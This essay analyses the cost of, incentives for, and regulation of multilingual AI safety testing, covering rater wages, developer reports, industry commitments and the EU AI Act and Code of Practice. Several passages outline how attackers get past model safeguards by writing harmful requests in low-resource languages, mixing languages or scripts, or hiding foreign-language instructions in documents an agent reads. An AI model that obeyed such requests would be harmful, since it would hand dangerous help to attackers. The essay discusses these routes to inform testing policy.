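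Machine translation costs almost nothing, but speakers of the language still have to check it. For *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026), language experts reviewed 200 translated question-and-answer pairs in each language and had to edit 72% of them overall. The share ranged from 43% in Turkish to 86% in Chinese, so most translations can need editing even in a language with plenty of digital text. In the joint exercise, the Cantonese drafts needed "massive post-editing efforts" because the software kept producing Mandarin instead.

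If a speaker has to read every prompt anyway, the main saving comes from not adapting it to local conditions. At the midpoints of the ranges Akinode and colleagues report, adapting a prompt takes about three and a half minutes longer than correcting it. For 699 prompts, the extra time comes to 41 hours, which costs between $360 and $730 at the two wages.

The best-known evidence of what a tester loses by saving this money comes from Wu and colleagues. They ranked 30 models by their scores on various benchmarks and compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for a benchmark built from real Chinese exams, but only 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU, an American exam-style test.

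This result is weaker than it sounds. It covers one language, and with 30 models some of the difference could be chance. The two tests also contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation. A version that human translators worked on reached 0.49, hardly better than the machine translation, which suggests the content mattered more than the wording. Translated science and arithmetic tests reached 0.82 and 0.86 in Chinese, well above the local exams.

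None of these tests concerns safety, but the pattern makes sense because arithmetic is the same everywhere, while much of what an exam covers is not. A request for help making a poison probably translates well, but a scam that imitates a local mobile payment service has to come from someone who has seen one. Vij and colleagues concluded from their own experience that testers should adapt prompts to each language and culture instead of translating them literally. Only a few hundred dollars per language is at stake, so even weak evidence justifies the adaptation.

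### Biological, chemical and cyber risks

The 699 prompts deal with more ordinary harms. It costs far more to test whether a model would help someone produce a pathogen, make a nerve agent or break into a power grid. Any Telugu speaker can see whether the model refused, but if it didn't, only a specialist can tell whether the instructions would work. Few microbiologists read Telugu and have a week available for testing.

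Specialists take longer and are paid more per hour. In *Beyond Prompts*, professional experts cost $48,920 per 10,000 translations and trained assessors about $6,500. The experts took about twice as long and earned about three and a half times as much per hour. The gap is probably wider for weapons scientists. Suppose two of them review 200 answers, each spending half an hour per answer at $100 an hour (all invented figures). The bill is $20,000. Two ordinary raters, each spending four minutes per answer at $18 an hour, would cost $480 for the same answers.

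Testers can save some money by dividing the work. A speaker of the language first sets aside the refusals, and a specialist then reads only the remaining answers, translated into English. But a translator who doesn't know chemistry may get a quantity or a reagent's name wrong, and the specialist would then judge a different recipe from the one the model gave.

Keeping dangerous prompts secret adds to the cost. Many of the speakers in the projects above came from online marketplaces such as Upwork and Prolific, which are unsuitable for handing out questions about nerve agents. For such questions, testers have to vet the speakers, keep the material on secured computers, and avoid sending it to an outside translation service. Canada's team took some care over data security even for its Cantonese prompts about privacy and copyright. Nobody can publish a good set of prompts about pathogens, so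 each developer has to write its own unless a trusted body, such as an AI safety institute, holds one for all of them.

### What cheaper AI does and doesn't change

Running the models is already a small expense. Putting all of *MuBench* through GPT-4o in 61 languages cost $6,441, or about $106 per language, and *MuBench* is a much bigger test than 699 prompts. AI translation, done with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, was the largest item in that project's budget. Models have become much cheaper since, so the same project today would probably spend most of its money on the human experts.

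In *TransLaw* (2025), a study of legal translation in Hong Kong, a human translation of one court judgment would cost $1,390 at a professional rate of $0.12 per word. An AI system can produce a draft for $0.35, and a human editor then charges about $463 to correct it. This cuts the total by two-thirds, to $464, but cheaper drafts could save at most another 35 cents because the rest is the editor's fee.

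AI can also draft the prompts. Azime and colleagues had Grok 3 write the scenarios, prompts and model answers in English, then translated them with Google's translation service. Speakers of each language checked the results at every stage. They found about 99% or more of the scenarios plausible in most languages, but only 85% in Wolof. Without the Wolof speakers, the team wouldn't have known that the Wolof scenarios were worse.

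Cheaper AI could save the most money on rating. *Beyond Prompts* used a single AI model to rate 10,000 translations for between $20 and $385, depending on the model. If a safety verdict costs about the same, an automated judge could rate the 1,398 answers in the worked example for $3 to $54, compared with $1,631 to $3,355 for people. However, AI judges are unreliable, and some often fail to return a verdict. When Azime and colleagues tested three models as judges of unsafe prompts in African languages, 71% of the judgments by Claude Fable 5 failed or were blocked, as were 36% of those by Gemini 3.8 Flash and almost none by GPT-5.6 Sol. The team stopped the Claude run early to save money.

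A compromise is to let the judge rate every answer and have speakers check a sample. Checking a quarter of the answers would cut the speakers' time in the example from 186 hours to 47 and save between $1,200 and $2,500. This works only where the judge makes few mistakes, and in the joint exercise it made too many in Japanese.

Even a small sample requires a team. *Beyond Prompts* notes that testers have to recruit, train and schedule raters largely from scratch for each language, while an AI workflow carries over from one language to the next. Finding and training two reliable Wolof raters takes about the same effort whether they then work 47 hours or 186.

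## What developers test without being required to

In the worked example, wages for testing one model in one more language for a year, with four releases, come to about $9,850 at $18 an hour. A large AI company could afford this for dozens of languages, but whether it does depends on what it gets in return.

### What a developer gains from testing

The commercial case for testing in Swahili depends on how much extra revenue the testing brings in, because a model that answers in Swahili earns money from Swahili speakers whether or not anyone has tested it. If each subscriber brought in $20 of profit a year (an invented figure), testing would have to attract or keep about 500 subscribers to cover its cost in the first year. That is a tiny share of Swahili speakers, but customers can't see what a developer tested, so few of them can choose a model on that basis.

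Customers can see whether a model is useful. They notice clumsy Swahili at once, but they may not be able to tell a wrong answer about swelling in pregnancy from a right one. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that speakers of low-resource languages get answers that are both more harmful and less useful. Their main figures come from a 2024 study of GPT-4 in 19 languages. Harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, and the model's success at following instructions fell from nearly 100% to about 80%. Lucas and colleagues say other researchers should replicate these figures, and the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested show no such uniform pattern. If both problems persist, though, developers have a stronger commercial reason to fix the poor instruction-following,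 because that is what drives customers away.

Some of these customers even pay more, because developers usually charge businesses by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and models split text in some scripts into many more tokens than English text. Lucas and colleagues cite costs up to 5.6 times higher for the same exchange. The developer doesn't necessarily make more profit, because more tokens also cost more to process.

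Concern for reputation probably encourages testing most in languages that journalists and investors read. A chatbot's racist reply in English can make headlines within a day, while the developer's head office may never hear about one in Hausa. The threat of lawsuits both encourages and discourages testing. A court may blame a developer for failing to test, but if the developer tests, finds a fault and releases the model anyway, there is a record that it knew.

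Developers' fear of misuse doesn't depend on how many people speak a language or how much they spend. Lucas and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded less than 1% of the time in English but more than half the time in Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Attackers who could try several low-resource languages succeeded nearly 80% of the time. Scots Gaelic has so few speakers that no developer would test it for the revenue. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a successful attack on a newer model could do more damage. Anthropic, for example, described the cyber capabilities of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the strongest of any models it had released.

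A developer that worries only about misuse can translate each request into English and run its English filters on the translation, which is cheaper than testing every language. Lucas and colleagues object that this adds delay and cost, loses the cultural context that shows whether a remark is harmful, and gives attackers a new weak point in the translation step. The loss of context probably matters less for a question about nerve agents than for an ethnic slur. These filters would not help the pregnant woman in Kenya, because her question is harmless.

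### Why developers may still hold back

A developer that publishes its Swahili safety-test prompts helps its rivals too. If it keeps them secret, outsiders can't check the results, and the developer gets less credit for them. The first developer to publish scores also takes a risk, because a poor result in Swahili makes it look worse than rivals that have published nothing.

Lucas and colleagues argue that developers' teams "will rationally underinvest in the long tail", meaning the thousands of languages with little data and little commercial demand, unless multilingual safety becomes a core requirement. The 207 research papers they reviewed contain no evidence about how companies set their budgets. Still, their prediction fits the two surveys of developers' reports, in which only about a fifth of models came with multilingual safety tests.

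A developer may also avoid looking for faults it expects to be expensive to fix. During training, many developers use a reward model, which scores answers to teach the main model which kind to prefer. According to Lucas and colleagues, reward models are correct 63–66% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49–50% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. They argue that developers therefore have to build safety in at an earlier and more expensive stage of training.

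Lucas and colleagues' own experiment suggests that repair is easier than that. They tested 20 safety filters on English dialects. On average, the filters classified 82.8% of texts correctly in standard American English and 67.1% across 50 dialects. Further training on examples in the dialects raised accuracy to 97.4% and removed nearly all of the average gap. The filters still missed more harmful text from six communities, by about six percentage points, which the researchers take as support for their view. For a developer deciding whether to pay, it seems more important that ordinary retraining fixed most of the problem once somebody had supplied examples. However, English dialects are an easy case because the models had already learned from vast amounts of English.

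### What developers report

Lucas and colleagues ask developers to publish how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses a harmless request in each language. They suggest testing 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of six levels of digital resources, and having fluent speakers review the results. For 25 languages, the wages in the worked example would come to about $250,000 in the first year. The harmless requests would cost extra because the 699 prompts don't include them.

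Developers describe their safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic (2026) published one in April for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the card's appendix, Anthropic tested the model's answers to harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and found minimal differences between the languages. Overall, 97.84% of the answers were harmless. The model refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, so it didn't reach that rate by refusing everything.

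That is good news for Hindi speakers, but it is much weaker evidence about Swahili, because all seven languages have tens of millions of speakers and a lot of digital text. The overall score would also be a poor guide without the comparison between languages. The model failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal drugs, although its overall failure rate was only about 2%. An average can hide a weak language in the same way. If a developer tested 20 languages equally and the model failed 25% of the time in just one, that language would add little more than one percentage point to the average failure rate.

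OpenAI says the safety tests for its 2025 model GPT-5 covered "multiple languages", a phrase that does not specify how many. It used language models to grade the answers. In the institutes' joint exercise, an automated judge made many more mistakes in some languages than in others, so a buyer would need to know which languages OpenAI tested and whether speakers of each had checked the grading.

Some multilingual results in safety reports measure general ability rather than safety. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, models that classify content according to a policy the user supplies. A health service could use one to filter its chatbot's answers. To measure the models' multilingual abilities, OpenAI used a general knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages, and the models did as well as the ones they were based on. OpenAI notes that these results don't directly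 assess how well the models classify content. To know whether the filter catches dangerous advice in its users' language, a deployer would still have to test it.

| Model | Languages | What the developer tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | Answers to harmful requests |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | "Multiple languages" | Whether answers break OpenAI's content policies |
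| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | 14 | General knowledge |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Eight | Answers to adversarial prompts |

Developers may do more than they publish, but the industry itself doesn't describe the situation as much better. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) states that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

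### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, several of these companies pledged to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations" and to share anonymized data on how people use AI. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the pledges, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The evaluations are meant to "ensure effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", according to the ministry's description, quoted in the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. For these evaluations, the companies will work with governments and local organizations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

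Fortune (2026) called the two promises "safety commitments", but the ministry used the word "effectiveness". A company could probably satisfy that wording with a general knowledge exam in Hindi that contained no harmful prompts.

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the summit, names 11 signatories. Seven are international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). The list doesn't include xAI or DeepSeek, but it may be incomplete, since the minister called 12 people onto the stage.

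In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the minister, Vaishnaw, described the commitments as voluntary and gave no budget, deadline, penalty or minimum number of languages. He introduced "two significant commitments" but listed four, three of which were versions of the promise about multilingual evaluation. The Asia Group gives a date only for the usage data, which the companies are to publish by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It expects them to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7. Because the speech set no minimum, a company could report progress after testing one extra language.

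It is hard to tell whether the promise has led to any testing that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Anthropic announced evaluations with three Indian organizations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, at the summit. Microsoft described its own plans two days before the minister's speech. Both companies must have started planning before the promise, although the approaching summit may have encouraged them.

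Most of the money announced that week was for other things. In *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, Smith and Crampton (2026) write that Microsoft is on pace to invest $50 billion in AI for the Global South by 2030, much of it in infrastructure. Wages for a first round of safety tests in 100 languages, estimated earlier at $650,000, would be about a thousandth of one percent of that. The comparison isn't quite fair, since data centers, unlike safety tests, earn money. A closer comparison is LINGUA Africa, a $5.5 million call for African language data and models led by the Masakhane African Languages Hub, Microsoft and the Gates Foundation, with support from the British government. The same sum would pay speakers for a first round of safety tests in more than 800 languages. Funders evidently can find millions for under-represented languages, but they have put this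 money into making AI work in those languages, which has to come before safety testing.

In April, four researchers from civil society groups and universities assessed the commitments in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026). They call the commitments a "massive step forward" and see them as a recognition that current tests don't capture the variety of the world's languages and contexts, but they also fear a "mere box-checking exercise". They think a useful test has to match where people use the model and what they use it for. An English health test translated into an Indian language might hardly mention tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. If a service gives advice on reproductive health in Tagalog, testers should ask about reproductive health in the Philippines as well as checking the model's Tagalog.

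This makes testing more expensive, because a developer can't reuse one Tagalog test for every service. It also strengthens the case for involving deployers, who know what their users ask. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities that helped them what they changed. They also want independent evaluations, and they criticize access programs that let a company pick its own evaluators. They call for more resources but don't say who should provide them. If developers provide them, someone else would have to choose the evaluators.

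One request from Bhatia and colleagues would cost developers almost nothing. Software companies often promise not to take legal action against people who look for security holes in good faith, and Bhatia and colleagues want AI companies to make the same promise to safety researchers. A university in Nairobi could then test a closed model's safeguards in Swahili without fear of a lawsuit, though it would still have to pay its raters.

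### Three tiers of languages

The Frontier Model Forum published its brief in July 2026. It mentions the New Delhi commitments and goes into more detail about which languages to test, but it covers a narrower set of dangers: advanced cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests dividing them into three tiers:

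- High-priority languages would get a full evaluation of what the model can do. Developers would choose these languages by the number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.
- Additional languages would get a basic evaluation.
- Low-resource languages would get a minimum safety floor and some targeted research.

The Forum doesn't say how many languages belong in each tier or what the minimum floor consists of. Its criteria can also conflict. It counts available resources as a reason to put a language in the top tier, but it also says developers should consider low-resource status when they assess risk. A developer that wanted to save money could cite the available resources and stay with the languages that are easiest to test.

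The Forum wants developers to include more languages in adversarial testing than these tiers suggest, since attackers can pick a language that has hardly any ordinary users. They can also mix languages in one request, write a language in an unusual script, or hide foreign-language instructions in a document that an AI agent will read. Mixing alone makes complete coverage impossible, since even 20 languages give 190 pairs.

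Some of the Forum's other advice would raise the cost per language. The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure may come from the model or from the filters around it. That could double the number of answers to rate. It also recommends measuring how much the model helps an attacker beyond what the attacker could find without it, which requires a separate baseline of web searches in each language. Export control laws may restrict who is allowed to read the prompts, so a developer can't simply send them to a rater abroad.

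The Forum also advises developers to break results down by language, type of harm and method of attack instead of giving a single score, and to report how much the raters disagreed. OpenAI, one of the Forum's founders, gave far less detail about GPT-5, referring to tests in "multiple languages".

The Forum calls AI safety institutes "natural partners" for writing tests in native languages. It argues that because they are publicly funded and know their own countries, they can bring together experts who speak the language and provide secure computers for dangerous material. This is a good argument for weapons testing, since a government can more easily find and vet chemists who speak the language than a foreign company can. But the Forum doesn't say who would pay. If the institutes supply the experts and the computers, taxpayers will bear much of the cost of making a commercial product safe.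 The Forum also says this testing is a priority for developers and deployers, so it isn't proposing to leave the work to governments.

Because the brief's scope is narrow, a developer could follow all of its advice and test whether a model helps with nerve agents in Swahili without testing its answers about pre-eclampsia. One would expect this gap if fear of misuse is the strongest incentive to test in languages that bring in little revenue.

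### AILuminate, a shared benchmark

Developers can avoid some of these problems by building tests together. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the benchmark tests models for 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

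If developers share the cost of writing the prompts, none of them has to worry that it is paying for its rivals. A common test also lets customers compare scores. They could directly compare two AILuminate results in Hindi, but not Anthropic's 97.84% with a rival's score on different prompts. Each developer would still have to pay for rating its own model's answers.

Smith and Crampton write that Microsoft is co-leading the expansion with companies and academic and government institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The partners have a pilot set of 7,000 prompts that combine text and images. They are creating the new tests directly instead of translating English ones. If the five languages have equal shares, each gets 1,400 prompts, twice as many as in the joint exercise. If each prompt takes an hour to write and check, at $18 an hour, the wages would come to $126,000, or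 about $25,000 per language, which is still a small amount for Microsoft.

Smith and Crampton say who is doing the work but not how the participants divide the cost. Since government institutions take part, the public may already be paying for some of it.

The choice of languages seems to depend on which partners came forward, much as Mustafa and Wu found with academic benchmarks. Hindi, Japanese and Korean are major languages of three partner countries, and Malay and Tamil are official languages of Singapore. A shared benchmark makes it cheaper for each developer to test the languages it includes, but somebody still has to pay to add each language. Swahili isn't among the eight current and planned languages, even though Kenya supplied the speakers who rated the Swahili answers in the joint exercise.

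## What AI laws require in languages other than English

A shared benchmark like AILuminate covers a language only if somebody volunteers to pay for it, but a law could compel developers to pay. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2025, requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models "with systemic risk" using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify any languages. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. A risk is systemic, roughly, if it comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale damage across the EU.

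Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't mention money, but a company normally bears the cost of its own legal duties. Recital 114, part of the law's preamble, leaves room for developers to test with their own staff or independent outsiders, and they would normally have to pay either. Article 55 doesn't require the hospital or bank that uses the model to do any of this testing.

The definition of systemic risk limits what a developer has to test for. If a request in Zulu gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, Europeans are in danger too, so the developer has to test for that. Wrong medical advice to a pregnant woman in Kenya has no effect on the EU. Even the same advice to a pregnant woman in Latvia would probably fall outside Article 55, because a systemic risk has to be specific to advanced abilities, and much weaker models also give bad medical advice.

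Since the article is short, the EU had independent experts write a longer document on how to comply with it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, list four risks that every company that signs must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
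- manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or from discrimination. Signing is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

### A clause about languages

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the chairs of the drafting groups published in March 2025, did mention languages. Its Measure II.4.8 required tests to match how people were expected to use the model. For example, developers were to cover "not only English" and make "best efforts" to cover all major European languages and any others the model supported.

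This duty was fairly weak because it applied only "as necessary" to assess a systemic risk and required only best efforts, so a developer could have tried, failed and still complied. The draft didn't define "major", so it is unclear whether Latvian or Maltese would have counted. It also said that English might be the best language for testing some abilities, such as programming. That seems reasonable, since a model that can write malicious software can do so whatever language the request is in, but the model may not refuse equally often in every language.

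Under the same measure, developers were to work, where possible, with "appropriately remunerated" experts or laypeople from civil society, universities and other groups with a stake in the matter. The drafters had added the words about pay in that version. A developer that consulted Latvian speakers about manipulation in Latvian would have had to pay them.

### What Microsoft asked for

Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, sent the German economy ministry a five-page response, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, on April 8, 2025. The document doesn't name its author, but Germany's public lobbying register lists it among seven submissions the company made on the AI Act, in the Lobbyregister entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024).

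Microsoft wanted to limit multilingual testing to languages that the developer "claims to support", and gave three reasons in *Key Considerations*. It argued that data reflecting particular languages and cultures are scarce across the industry, and that developers lack tools for measuring and reducing systemic risks in other languages at scale. It also argued that, because resources are limited, developers should spend them on the languages they claim to support while the industry coordinates the development of new tests.

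The point about tools is somewhat convincing, at least for tests about weapons, which need specialists who are hard to find in most languages. Coordination also makes sense, and Microsoft has since put it into practice with AILuminate.

The point about data is weaker for most European languages. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, sorted the EU's 24 official languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and counted how many people in the EU speak each as their first language:

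| Languages | First-language speakers in the EU |
| --- | --- |
| English | 9.2 million |
| Other high-resource languages | 326.9 million |
| Medium-resource languages | 83.3 million |
| Low-resource languages | 2.2 million |

By this count, 78% of people speak a high-resource language other than English, and only about one in 200 speaks a low-resource one. A shortage of text is no reason to skip German or Polish. Good safety tests in Polish may still be scarce, but developers can pay for them. At $18 an hour, adapting the 699 prompts from the joint exercise and rating one model's answers would cost about $4,800 per language, or $111,000 for all 23 official languages other than English. Wages in much of the EU are higher, and weapons experts cost far more. Still, Kanepajs and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at over $100 million in 2024.

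Crude tools already existed at the time. Kanepajs and colleagues machine-translated 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts into every official EU language, ran them on five models and had another model classify the answers. The 24,000 answers cost $134.54. For two of the five models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, harmful requests succeeded more often in languages with less text online. The test wasn't very accurate. The researchers checked 19 harmful prompts that models had accepted in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation. They also never compared the automated judge with human raters. But a developer could use such a test to find the languages that need a closer look, at least for more ordinary kinds of harm.

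### What survived in the final Code

The final safety chapter doesn't mention languages. Samwald and colleagues kept the requirement that tests match the "expected use context", now in Appendix 3, but their example is about giving the model the same software tools in testing as in use. They also require tests in the relevant "modalities", such as text, images and audio. The wording about pay is gone too. A recital still refers to engaging experts and laypeople from civil society, but it doesn't mention money.

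Microsoft had asked for a narrower duty to test other languages, and the final text contains no explicit duty at all. It would be easy to conclude that lobbying killed the clause, but the record of Microsoft's other requests is mixed:

| Subject | Third draft | What Microsoft wanted | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Languages | Best efforts to cover major European languages and others the model supports | Only languages the developer claims to support | Not mentioned |
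| Tests by outside evaluators before release | Required | Optional | Required, with exceptions |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Several team members must have a relevant PhD, three years' experience or similar | No fixed requirements | The same kinds of qualifications, as indications |
| Harmful manipulation | On the list of risks that developers must assess | Off that list | On the list |

It is unclear why the clause disappeared. The drafters gave Microsoft little of what it wanted on outside evaluators and manipulation, so they evidently didn't just follow its wishes. They also shortened the whole Code, and the clause was easy to cut because it was only an example. Many others had also given feedback, with more than 330 responses to each of the first two drafts. Microsoft's letter to the ministry came nine days after the March 30 deadline for official feedback given in the opening statement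 to the *Third Draft* (2025). The ministry may still have passed the request on, since the drafters also met representatives of the member states, or Microsoft may have made the same point in the official survey.

### Does the Code still require tests in other languages?

A regulator could argue that Appendix 3 requires testing in languages other than English. Evaluators have to be at least as good at getting dangerous help out of a model as the people likely to misuse it. Anyone can translate a harmful request into a language such as Zulu, so an evaluator who tried only English would be doing less than an amateur attacker could. Developers also have to check how well their safeguards resist jailbreaking and whether anyone has already got around them.

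Appendix 3 also requires, more generally, that test results be a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A refusal rate measured in English is a doubtful guide to how the model behaves in Hungarian, given the gap between English and Japanese in the joint exercise.

A developer's lawyer would reply that the drafters removed a sentence about languages, and could add that a test has to be only as broad as is appropriate for the risk. However, Samwald and colleagues include a recital under which the measures should be read in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk. That favors the regulator, at least on weapons and cyberattacks, where using an untested language is an obvious way to get around a model's safeguards. The recital gives much less protection to someone who asks an ordinary question in Hungarian and gets a bad answer.

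Even if the regulator is right, the developer chooses the languages first and may have to defend its choice later. It must send a report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, describing how it ran its tests and including at least five random samples from each relevant test, so the AI Office could often tell whether a developer had tested only in English. The public might not be able to tell, because the developer has to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

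The Code also contains an exemption that could reward developers for not testing in other languages. A developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has already passed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on simple tests of dangerous abilities, apart from trivial differences, and there must be no "known" differences between them that would foreseeably raise the risk. Suppose the new model refuses harmful requests as reliably as the old one in English but much less reliably in Thai. A developer that had tested only in English could honestly say it knew of no difference. If it had also tested in Thai, it would know about this one and lose the exemption.

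### Testing only the languages a developer claims to support

Microsoft's proposal would have given developers a reason to claim support for fewer languages. Suppose a model answers in 100 languages and its developer claims to support 30. Under the proposed limit, the developer would have to test only those 30. If it removed ten from the list, the model would still answer in all 100, but the developer would save nearly $100,000 in the first year, at the earlier estimate of $9,850 per language.

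Developers would keep claiming to support a language wherever the claim was worth more to them than the test cost. No large company would stop supporting German to save $9,850, because business customers would go elsewhere. Developers would be most likely to drop languages whose speakers bring in little money, so the limit would take protection from the people who already have the least. The third draft had a similar weakness, since it also referred to languages "supported by the model", but it named the major European languages separately, so a developer couldn't avoid testing those by changing its website.

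Microsoft's position has some merit. If only supported languages need tests, a claim of support means that somebody has tested the language, and a deployer such as Jacaranda would know that it had to arrange its own tests in any other language. A duty to test every language a model can answer in would be impossible to meet. It could also lead developers to block small languages, and speakers might prefer an untested model to none.

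The argument is stronger for honest users than for attackers, who don't care which languages a developer supports. Three of the four risks on the Code's list mainly involve deliberate misuse. For weapons and cyberattacks, limiting testing to supported languages would leave out some of the languages attackers are most likely to try. That would go against later advice from the Frontier Model Forum, which Microsoft helped to found.

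Kanepajs and colleagues had already proposed a rule that treats these two purposes differently. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, initially in the 24 official EU languages, and their models' resistance to jailbreaks in every natural language. The researchers wanted reporting to be mandatory but did not yet want a minimum score, because there was no generally accepted test to base one on. They expected public results to make developers compete, and noted that disclosure rules in other industries had gradually led to stricter standards. Under this plan, a developer couldn't reduce its duties by claiming to support fewer languages. But nobody could test every natural language, so someone would have to choose a sample.

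They also cite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds of language, and Article 22 requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity. A model that was safe in French but unsafe in Latvian could, they argue, lead to a violation of Article 21. However, the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states, so it is a stronger basis for changing the Code than for suing a developer. Swahili speakers in Kenya would benefit only indirectly, because developers usually offer the same model worldwide, and only if the tests included Swahili.

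### Free access for outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model for testing after release. This access must include the most capable version on the market, a version with as few safeguards as possible, and any reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

The version without safeguards would be particularly useful for testing other languages. When a model refuses a dangerous request in Hausa, an evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered it. If the version without safeguards produces only nonsense, there was little danger. If it gives a clear answer, safety depends heavily on the refusal, and the evaluator should try harder to get past it.

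Free access saves very little money, though. At the rate Kanepajs and colleagues paid in 2024, running 699 prompts on one model would cost about $4. A newer model that writes long chains of reasoning might cost many times that, but probably still far less than the speakers' wages.

The Code doesn't set a fee for these evaluators. It lists "bug bounties", payments to people who find faults, among several methods that developers must consider when they monitor a released model. A developer could offer one for successful jailbreaks in Yoruba. But bounties pay only for faults, so someone who spent three weeks testing a model in Yoruba and found none would earn nothing.

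The rules require more support for evaluators before release. Unless an exception applies, signatories have to appoint outside evaluators and give them adequate time, information, computing and "other resources". Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The rules don't mention a fee here either, but qualified people are unlikely to work unpaid for a month, so developers probably pay for most of this testing. Evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, so a team that spoke only English could qualify.

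Evaluators must also be independent of the developer, which includes having no "financial dependence" on it. An ordinary fee presumably doesn't break this rule, since otherwise no evaluator could work for pay. But a small group that specializes in Latvian or Hausa could have trouble meeting the rule, because one contract with a large developer might make up most of its income.

Measure 3.5 grants part of the legal protection that Bhatia and colleagues requested from AI companies in 2026. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the developer also sets the criteria for admitting evaluators, and one that demanded a long record of testing advanced models would exclude most people who could test in Yoruba.

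Under these measures, only small and medium-sized developers might receive public money. They may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" to help them work with outside evaluators.

### When the European Commission does the testing

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2, 2026, the European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do so to investigate a systemic risk, or when the developer's information isn't enough to show compliance.

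Detailed rules followed a few days later and entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, and make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

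Here the public pays the evaluators. The Commission can pick experts from a standing list, take them from its scientific panel or hire them through public procurement. According to the preamble to the panel's rules, members should receive "adequate remuneration" for work the AI Office requests. The developer has to provide access and pay any cost of doing so.

These powers don't depend on which languages a developer supports. The Commission could hire Latvian speakers to attack a model in Latvian, and if they succeeded, the developer would have to explain why its own tests had missed the problem. Even a small chance of this might persuade developers to test more languages at their own expense, which would be a cheap result for the taxpayer. But the Commission has to choose its cases, and the regulation doesn't tell it to look at languages. (It does contain a language rule for paperwork: a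 developer's written defense must be in an official EU language.)

A company that builds a product on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer, which could bring a neglected language to the Commission's attention. Such a company may be the first to notice that the safeguards work badly in Bulgarian, for example, but it would need evidence and might have to pay for some of the testing to get it.

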